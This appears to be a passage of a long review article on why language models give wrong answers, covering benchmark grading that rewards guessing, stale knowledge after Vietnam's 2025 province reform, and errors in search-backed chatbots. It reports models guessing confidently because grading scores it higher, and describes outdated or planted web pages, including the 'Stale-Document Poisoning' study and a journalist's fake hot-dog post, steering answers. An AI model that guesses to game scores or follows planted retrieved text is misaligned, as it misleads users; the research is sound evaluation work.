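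Search is another way to avoid these errors. Kalai and Vempala recommend letting a model consult a database of facts, even one built from its own training text. If a birthday appears in a single obituary and a search engine finds it, the model only has to read the date. The singleton rate then no longer limits the whole system. But when the search finds nothing useful, the model must still guess or abstain.

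### Grading that rewards guessing

Base models seldom abstain in the middle of a statement because, as Kalai and Vempala note, few texts begin a claim and then break off to admit that the writer doesn't know. Developers can later train a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 people, and it has never seen any of those dates. If it guesses every time, it will get about three right by luck and state about 997 false dates, but it will still rank above a model that always abstains, which states no false dates and scores zero.

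Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including the multiple-choice knowledge tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and the scoring guide may still place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a false statement.

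Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, does not distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong, according to figures that Ravikumar reproduces. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet got 5.7% right and 19.3% wrong, and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o-mini had the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly five times as many wrong answers.

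Benchmarks that penalize false answers already exist, but Kalai and colleagues think a few of them cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. They would instead change the main benchmarks by stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. Search does not remove the need for this change, because a model that finds nothing still scores higher on average by guessing.

### Whether grading causes models to guess

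The arithmetic of guessing is indisputable, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the rules and wants a high score. A benchmark can change a model only through how developers use it, and Ravikumar distinguishes two uses. Developers may train a model on the benchmark's questions and reward right answers, which directly encourages guessing. Or they may use the scores to choose which model to release, which encourages guessing only if the candidates differ in how much they guess and the scores influence the choice.

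Ravikumar cites two findings about the training route. After Yin and colleagues rewarded models for solving school mathematics problems, the models more often tried to use software tools that were not available, although the training had involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining when they should, across 20 sets of questions, but this average comes from only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues also saw more attempts to use unavailable tools when they switched a model into reasoning mode without any new training, so reasoning itself may cause some of the harm that Ravikumar attributes to rewards.

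There is also evidence that grading alone does not determine how much models guess. Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining through later training, while the main benchmarks kept grading the same way. Models from developers that face the same benchmarks also differ greatly in how much they guess. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon abstains far more often than Claude Fable 5.1. All-or-nothing grading probably does more to preserve guessing than to create it, because base models already guess and developers who care about their rankings have little to gain by stopping them.

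Ravikumar still considers new grading rules necessary, conjecturing that later training helps when a model can detect its own uncertainty but not when it is confident and wrong. Ravikumar would no longer consider them necessary if later training alone brought errors below 10% on a benchmark of questions that cannot be answered with the information and tools available. But new grading rules may not do better when a model is confident and wrong. A test-taker who feels certain of a wrong answer will give it whatever the penalty, so a penalty can work only if the model has some sign that its answer might be wrong.

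## Facts that have changed

A model can be confident and wrong because it learned something that used to be true. The theorem about rare facts does not cover these outdated answers, because they may appear in thousands of training documents.

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam's administrative reform changed thousands of facts at once. It cut the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest units, with 3,321. Bình Dương province became part of Ho Chi Minh City, and its former ward of Lạc An is now part of a ward called Thường Tân. A few places, such as the ward of Mù Cả in Lai Châu province, did not change. Closed-book questions about these places fall into four cases, depending on what the model has learned.

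| Case | Example | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changed after the cutoff | Lạc An's province, for a model trained on text up to 2024 | The old province, the only one the model has learned |
| The fact changed shortly before the cutoff, and few documents give the new version | Lạc An's new ward, for a model trained on text up to late 2025 | The old ward, or a guess |
| The model has learned both versions | Lạc An's province, for a model trained on plenty of text about the reform | Often still the old province |
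| The fact did not change | Mù Cả's province | The right province, if the model has learned it |

A wrong answer alone doesn't show which case applies. "Bình Dương" could come from a model whose training data never mentioned the reform or from one that learned about it thoroughly. Benchmarks don't always separate the cases either. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into stable ones, "evolved" ones that changed after a model's cutoff, and "uncharted" ones that first appeared after it. This separates questions likely to get an outdated answer from those likely to get a fabricated one, but it doesn't isolate facts that changed shortly before the cutoff.

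### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a single cutoff date for each model. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5* lists two, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". Both are January 2026 for this model, but the first could be earlier for a model whose knowledge becomes patchy before its training text ends.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that most closely matches a model's knowledge. To estimate it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so they took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

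The open model Pythia had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in its training text. RedPajama, another open model, was trained on a copy from 2023 but best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles that the researchers found in its training text were versions from before 2023. Even a recent crawl of the web picks up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it often misses copies that differ slightly. Pythia's training text offset this by including the 2020 copy three times. A version of Pythia trained without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

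Older versions of a fact would outnumber newer ones even without these flaws, because they have had longer to accumulate. Suppose the press mentions a company's chief executive 1,000 times a year. If she holds the job for ten years and a successor takes over six months before a model's cutoff, the training text will contain about 10,000 mentions of her in the role and 500 of her successor.

The verb tenses a model predicts give a better estimate of when its training text ends than perplexity does. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "will". On average across 13 models, the first year for which present and future forms were more probable than past ones was within about 10 months of the true cutoff. Estimates based on perplexity were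 off by 2.7 years.

Some of that gap is probably real, although Van Adrichem and colleagues treat it as error. A model can be trained on text up to one date and still best match Wikipedia as it stood years earlier. The training text of OLMo2-7B, for example, ended in December 2023, but the tense method gives 2024 and the perplexity method gives September 2018.

Both methods need the model's computed probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the average dropped. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, which fits its stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked for its cutoff, however, Grok-4 gave a date a year too early.

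Claude Sonnet 4 had a partial cutoff. Its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, nearly two years before its stated cutoff of January 2025, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer trained it on text up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text.

Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of questions before the first drop and 47% after it. If every refusal scored zero, its average score on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods. It either had less information about the later period or refused more readily, but its answers were no worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was riskier. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff, but it declined only 32% of the later questions. By the same calculation, its average on the questions it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28.

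### Models that know the new map but answer from the old one

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the Vietnamese reform to test whether models that know the newer version of a fact answer with it. Official tables show what became of every old ward, so each question has an exact current answer and, where something changed, an exact outdated one.

Places that the reform did not change served as controls. In one part of the study, Phan and Nguyen grouped wards by whether their province had merged with another and whether the ward itself had changed. Seven small models that had no information about the reform got 73–91% of questions right where neither had changed, and at most 1% where both had. Where both had changed, 88–95% of their answers would have been right before the reform. The controls therefore show that most of the errors were stale answers. High scores on the controls don't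 establish that the models have learned Vietnamese geography, because each control question contains the name of the place it is about, and a model can do well by answering as if nothing has changed.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave each of 67 models the old addresses of at least 80 wards whose province had merged into one with a different name, and asked which province each ward is in. They asked each question in three forms: one plain, one beginning with "As of" and a month after the reform, and one beginning with "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units". They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the questions in the last form.

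Twenty models passed this test. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers excluded two others that passed but left too many answers blank. On the plain questions, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time, and the other six did so 24–55% of the time. Adding a date, with no hint that anything had changed, raised six models to 100%. It worked less well for others, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which still gave only the old province for 62% of the dated questions.

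These figures make some of the answers to plain questions look more misleading than they were. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its answers, but in 70% it named the old province and then mentioned the change, so a reader would usually have learned of the reform.

Models that have not stored the new map can still answer correctly when the question mentions the reform. MiniMax-M3, which failed the test, went from 0% to 43% correct with this hint, probably by guessing which neighbour a province had joined. Adding only a date hardly helped it, so correct answers to the dated questions are better evidence that a model had stored the new province.

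The researchers also asked about wards whose province had kept its name, to check whether mentioning a date makes models report changes that never happened. For GPT-6 and most of the Claude models that knew about the reform, accuracy on these wards changed by no more than 3 points. But Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed many of the wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points.

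Copying the province from the address explains little about the old answers, since 19 of the 20 models still gave only the new province at most 11% of the time when the address left the province out. Some models may have assumed that a question naming an abolished district was about the old map. When the question used a ward's current name and no district, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first about nine times in ten. But a DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the ward names that had also existed before the reform.

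### Where the date appears

Many chatbots already receive today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before a user's question. Phan and Nguyen tested whether a date there works as well as one in the question, using 80 addresses that left out the province. The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province.

| Position of the date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
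|---|---|---|
| "Today is" and a date, in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of" and a date, in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

The rows differ in wording as well as position, but position matters by itself. Moving the "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a model treats a date in the system prompt as the current date, but a date in the question as the period the question is about.

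Reasoning alone did not solve the problem. On questions with no date, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province in 51% of answers without reasoning and 9% with it, partly because it named both provinces more often when reasoning. Reasoning helped most when the question contained a date, raising Claude Haiku 5.5's result from 20% to 94%. Even when the date was in the system prompt, it affected some reasoning models more than others. Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 90% of its answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always named both provinces, with the old one first.

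Letting a model look up the date did not help much either. Six models had access to a tool that returns today's date, with reasoning off and no instruction to use it. Five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

A model can state the right year without behaving as if it were that year. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2-1B to use a year in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 years. When they asked for the current year, the model gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the newer models they tested, the tenses matched 53% of the time. The researchers conclude that models learn verb tenses from the bulk of their training text and learn to state the year in later training, so changing one does not change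 the other.

Dates in system prompts can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the date shifted mathematical reasoning scores by up to 14%. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026), switching between two plausible dates changed whether an answer was right on a median of 6.6% of test questions.

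Small differences in the Vietnamese results could have causes other than the meaning of the date. Phan and Nguyen report that an opening phrase with no content added at most 5 points, that repeated runs varied by up to 10 points, and that 80 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Moving the date from the system prompt to an "as of" phrase in the question cut GPT-6's old-only answers by 74 points, which is far too much to be noise. The same change cut them by only 8 points for Tencent's HY4, which may be noise. Phan and Nguyen planned the comparison of plain and dated questions in advance, but not the experiments on where the date appears.

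### Other comparisons of changed and unchanged facts

The preference for older versions extends beyond Vietnam. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a benchmark built from announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. For each of the 12 models tested, the correct answer was the latest one published before that model's cutoff, so later changes did not count against it.

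Accuracy on changed facts was up to 31 points lower than on unchanged facts from the same sources. GPT-5-mini, for example, correctly answered 55% of questions about unchanged facts from the Amazon announcements and 30% of questions about changed ones. Some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the two sets of questions cover different things. But 23–54% of answers to questions about changed facts were outdated, and outdated answers were more common than answers that had never been right.

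When a model had given an outdated answer in its own words, it picked the current one from a list of options 32–45% of the time, depending on the source. Some of those choices must have been lucky guesses, so the models had stored a smaller share of the current facts. Adding the current date to the question generally did not help. Phan and Nguyen note that the dates in this test fell before the models' cutoffs, which may explain why the result differs from theirs.

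WikiRecentChanges, a benchmark by Wallat and colleagues, pairs about 2,400 facts that changed in the public database Wikidata during 2025 with a similar number that did not. According to Phan and Nguyen, telling models the date and their cutoff mostly produced small gains. Knowing the date cannot help with a change that happened after a model's cutoff, because the model has no newer version to recall.

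Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but does not give in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as heads of state, chief executives and coaches. For each model, they kept only the changes where it gave the new holder a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 4–10% of these, the model favoured the new holder when the question included a date but the old holder when it did not. Copying part of the model's internal state from the dated question to the undated one switched the answer in most of these cases. However, the researchers could not reliably detect the conflict from internal states in advance.

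That rate is much lower than in the Vietnamese study, which tested larger models on a single reform. Neither figure measures how often chatbots give outdated answers to the questions people usually ask.

### Why stale answers are not a problem of rarity

A system that judged risk by how often a subject appears in the training text would miss many stale answers. In all four models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the preference for the old office-holder was strongest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%, though these are probably among the best-covered offices in the training text. Having many relevant documents makes an answer more likely to be right only if the fact has not changed. If it has, the same documents strengthen the outdated answer.

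Learning more facts does not necessarily remove the preference. Of the 13 Claude models in the Vietnamese study, the four oldest had no information about the reform. The other nine did, but seven of them named the new province alone in at most 10% of their answers to plain questions. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so in just over 50%, so developers may be making progress.

The greater number of older documents is a plausible cause of the preference, but neither study establishes that it is. Phan and Nguyen did not examine any training text, and Hossain and colleagues tested the idea only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

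Recent changes can be especially hard for models to know when little has been written about them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 could name the successor of all 29 provinces that had disappeared, even without a date in the question. But when asked which new ward an old one now belongs to, they were right only 65% and 40% of the time, respectively, even when the question named the reform. Four other models knew the new province of 68–84% of the wards in the main experiment, but could give the new name of at most 4% of renamed wards. News coverage of the 34 provinces was extensive, while most Vietnamese wards don't have a Wikipedia article. A date in the question can help a model recall a new province it has learned, but a model that never learned which ward Lạc An now belongs to has to look it up.

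## How web search changes which questions go wrong

A search can find a page that gives Lạc An's new ward. But searching also makes the answer depend on which pages the system finds and how the model uses them, so one bad page can lead to a wrong answer even when the question is about a famous, settled fact.

### Five steps that can fail

Answering a question with web search takes five steps. The table shows how each step could go wrong when someone in Britain asks how much tax they will owe on selling some shares.

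| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model answers from memory, with rates that have since changed |
| Writing the query | The query leaves out "UK" and brings up American tax rules |
| Ranking the results | The search engine puts a popular old guide above the tax authority's current page |
| Reading the pages | The model takes the rate for the wrong income band |
| Composing the answer | The model adds a tax-free allowance that it remembers from an earlier year |

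When the British consumer organisation Which? asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. The chatbots also tended to give American information unless a question made clear that the user was in the UK. An outdated rate could come from the model's memory or from an old page, so the error alone doesn't show which step failed.

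Even if each of the five steps worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one answer in ten would be wrong.

### Questions about the day's news

News from the past few hours is a good test of search because no model can have learned it in training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected new articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions per service. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a quotation or the host city of the latest Russia-Ukraine peace talks.

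With search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead means little, since it also generated the questions. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores apply only to chatbots from early 2026.

Turning search off cut accuracy on the North American questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4 went from about 1 error in every 25 questions to about 12 in every 25. Random guessing would get 20% right, so if the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 39% to 51% of the answers. They probably knew fewer, because background knowledge of a continuing story can help a model rule out options.

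The answer options also helped when search was on. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy was 87% with them and about 71% without. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't normally supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use. Accuracy in ordinary use may be lower still, because the test questions were precisely worded and stated the date.

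Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from the main test by cause. In 39%, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 33% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Another 8% came from overriding a page's content with the model's own beliefs, and only 3% came from misreading the right page. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The categories are rough, since all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors. A failed search may also result from the model rather than the search engine, because the model writes the query and chooses which results to use.

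Some of the errors would be defensible outside the test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the study's authors, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. A chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave the widely repeated figure of 10–12%. The test counted this as wrong, although the sources differ.

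Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79%, against 89–91% in the other five languages, although the models read and wrote Hindi fluently. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any other website, including Hindi news sites. Part of the gap comes from the choice of stories. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, and the chatbots answered questions on these topics less accurately in every language. But accuracy was still lower in Hindi when the researchers compared only education stories. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages rank higher in the search results.

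Rare facts therefore remain risky when a model can search, but rarity now depends on how many pages the search engine can find, and in which language. Failed searches clustered around local incidents, minor officials and statements by people who get little coverage elsewhere. A fact can also be hard to find because a publisher restricts AI companies' access. The BBC tells their software not to collect its pages and has threatened legal action against companies that do. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two OpenAI models almost never did. Some of Grok 4's lead over them may come from access to the articles the questions were based on.

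### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember a name or mix up two events when they ask a question. To test how AI systems handle such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 100 English questions that each contained one false detail. For example, a BBC article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate. It listed 53% among the options, but the right choice was "Insufficient information to answer".

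The four chatbots in this part of the study got 88–96% of ordinary questions right over the same days. The table shows their results on questions with a false detail. A chatbot "noticed" the false detail if it pointed it out or corrected it in its reasoning.

| Chatbot | Noticed the mistake | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
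| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Gemini 3 Pro noticed the most mistakes but came second in accuracy. On at least 25 of the 100 questions, it noticed the mistake but still chose a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on at least 32. Grok 4 was right on at least 11 questions without noticing the mistake. Suzgun and colleagues credit its search, which often found the true facts despite the misleading question. Grok 4 could also have chosen "Insufficient information" because no page supported the other options.

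GPT-5 did little better than blind guessing, which would get 17% right. It accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Search can reinforce this mistake, because a model that accepts a false detail searches for pages that fit it and treats them as support. A model that detects the false detail but picks the wrong answer may still serve its user better, if it mentions the problem in its reply.

These rates don't estimate how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the researchers designed each mistake to be hard to spot. Chatbots can miss simpler mistakes too. According to TechRound, the consumer group Which? asked a question that gave the annual limit for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure.

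### Google's AI Overviews

Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results, so many people now get search-backed answers without opening a chatbot. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test these summaries on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report, states that 85% of the summaries were correct in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

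Over the same period, the share of correct summaries whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi counted a summary as fully supported only if the linked passages backed every claim in it, so the 56% can include summaries with a well-sourced answer and one unsupported side detail. By this standard, 39% of the Gemini 3 summaries were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi used its own software to check whether the passages Google linked to supported each summary, and staff reviewed only a small sample by hand. Gemini may also have read other passages, which were not part of the check.

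A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about 3 points of their SimpleQA results on a smaller version that Google has corrected. This answers the objection about wrong answers better than the one about what people search for. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors. But OpenAI also chose questions whose answers should not change over time, so the test is a poor measure of how often answers are out of date.

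Some of the errors came from poor sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. One of the three linked pages gave no date, another was vague, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. In other cases Google found the right page and misused it. It linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

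A single page can decide the answer when few pages cover a subject. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and named himself the winner. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have to compete with many accurate pages.

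### Outdated pages

Search doesn't always prevent stale answers either. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks in which staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Many of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure.

Several also presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the country. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Wales, while many people in England pay for theirs. Asking every day also exposed inconsistent answers, which a single round of questions would have missed.

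Web search can find a correct page only after someone has published it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before it published its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Once the articles were online, some models cited them and corrected themselves, but others repeated the error. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

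An outdated page can cause a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or the rules of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to government agencies. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave the model one outdated document and asked again.

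A Llama model abandoned 30% of its right answers, and a Qwen model 37%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures are a fairer measure of how well the models judge a source, because in the second case the models were obeying an instruction. However, developers who tell a model to rely on retrieved pages to prevent fabrication may make it more likely to give up right answers when those pages are outdated. A stronger model is not necessarily safer, since GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

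These results come from roughly 50 questions for each of the first two models, and each model was given only one document. A real search usually returns several pages, and one of them may be current. In the main comparison, models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help a model recognise an outdated document. For 50 of the changes, they varied only the date of the question, so that the same document was valid at one date and outdated at the other. The date alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 to 50, depending on the format. As in the Vietnamese study, the models often did not use the date they were given. Adding this information is hard on the open web, where old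 pages rarely include a notice that their advice has expired.

Another approach is to rank newer pages higher. The researchers tried this on sets of three documents, one current and two outdated, with a formula that combined relevance and recency. When the documents had accurate dates, the share of right answers that turned wrong fell by 5–10 percentage points. Without dates, the formula made little difference, and wrong dates could push an outdated page to the top.

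### Questions that no page can answer

Some questions have no answer, and searching can do harm by turning up pages that seem to help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The rest concern things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A model passes on these if it abstains, points out the problem or asks for clarification.

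Access to search raised nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their average rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped by more than half. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. For most models, search improved accuracy far more than it reduced correct abstention.

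The harm can grow with the number of searches. In a test that allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, while its abstention rate kept falling. GPT-4o mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones in the same conversation.

Xie and colleagues suggest that models treat unanswerable questions as ones that need more searching because people seldom write about what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that there was no answer. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the documents contained such signs, compared with 16–20% when none did. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since writers are more likely to point out a problem when it is obvious. Adding invented documents with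 such signs to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because they ranked too low to reach the models.

Instructions worked better. Telling models they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question had an answer raised abstention by 10–13 points on average. Each method lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by less than 2 points.

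### Rules for deciding when to search

A system that searches every time will sometimes spoil an answer that the model had right. Let *p* be the chance that the model's closed-book answer is right. Suppose search corrects a share *f* of wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of right ones. Searching makes a right answer more likely only if

(1 − *p*) × *f* > *p* × *b*, which is the same as *p* < *f* ÷ (*f* + *b*)

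If search corrects 60% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong (invented figures), the system should search whenever *p* is below 86%. If search makes 30% of right answers wrong, the threshold falls to 67%. Accounting for the computing cost of search lowers the threshold further. In Xie and colleagues' test, access to search doubled the average computing cost of each correct response.

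A system can't observe *p* directly, so it needs a substitute. Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, used the popularity of a question's subject. Their system searched only when popularity fell below a threshold, set separately for each kind of question, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. This reduced the number of searches, and with large models it was also more accurate than searching every time. Retrieved text sometimes led the models to give wrong answers about popular subjects when they would have been right without it.

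But a rule based on popularity would skip the search for a famous country's new head of state or a famous bridge's opening year, which models often get wrong. A system could instead decide by the kind of fact, looking up office-holders, prices, tax rates and laws regardless of how famous the subject is. This would prevent many outdated answers, but the system would have to recognise which facts are likely to have changed. Provinces seldom change, so such a rule could easily have missed the Vietnamese reform.

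Letting the model decide whether to search is the simplest option, but a model that has learned only the old version of a fact has no obvious reason to look it up. Models also don't always use the tools they have. In the Vietnamese study, models that could look up the date didn't always do so.

A more cautious rule would combine these triggers and skip the search only when the subject is well known and the fact is unlikely to have changed. Because this rule would search more often than either trigger alone, the system would also need to limit the number of searches and have the model check first whether the question has an answer. Even then, the pages may contradict each other, and a single page may contradict itself, as Wikipedia's page on the Bob Marley Museum did.

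## Questions on which sources disagree

Strictly, a question is contested when credible sources give incompatible answers, as they do on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. Search results can look just as mixed for four other kinds of question, even though the pages may not disagree about the facts.

Sources can disagree because a question is underspecified, so that several answers are right. For example, the world's biggest airport is King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia by land area, but Atlanta's by passenger numbers. Other facts differ by place, like prescription charges within the UK. Sources may also disagree because a fact has changed and old pages contradict new ones, or because a falsehood is circulating about a settled fact, although no credible source supports it.

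The right kind of answer depends on the question. Someone who asks about a voting deadline in Ohio needs the current deadline, and a balanced summary of what various pages say would be useless. But if someone asks about fasting and diabetes, the system would mislead them by picking one study and reporting its result as settled.

### Recognising the kind of conflict

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions on which sources disagree into five types and describes a good answer for each type. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions, each with about nine pages from Google Search. Two annotators labelled every question and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

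| Type of conflict | Example | What a good answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | When the Titanic set sail: pages give "10th April 1912" or "April 1912" | States the answer without hedging | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving in cities: it depends on the city | Combines the answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes: some pages recommend it, others advise against it | Describes the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
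| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage: 35, 37 or 38, depending on the page's age | Gives the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When season 5 of *Prison Break* came out: one page gives the date of the last episode | Ignores the wrong page | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues count both underspecified questions and facts that differ by place as complementary information, and they expect the model to combine the possible answers. But when a rule depends on where the user lives, asking for their location would often be more helpful than listing every version. The number of questions of each type reflects how the researchers chose them, not how often people meet that type. The benchmark has only five cases of misinformation, so it shows little about how models handle false pages.

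The researchers gave five models the definitions and the pages and asked them to name the type of conflict. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65% of the time, compared with the 35% it would have scored by always choosing "none".

They also had models answer the questions and checked whether each answer did what the question's type calls for. With ordinary instructions, 59–68% did, as judged by a language model that agreed with human judges 89% of the time. Measuring accuracy would have missed many of the failures. Only 228 of the 458 questions have a single right answer. The models' replies to those included it 87–92% of the time, but a reply that included it could still mislead. One gave 4 April 2017 as the premiere date of the *Prison Break* season and, in the next sentence, said that it "was released" on 30 May. Accuracy is the wrong measure for the other 230 questions, which have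 no single answer to check against.

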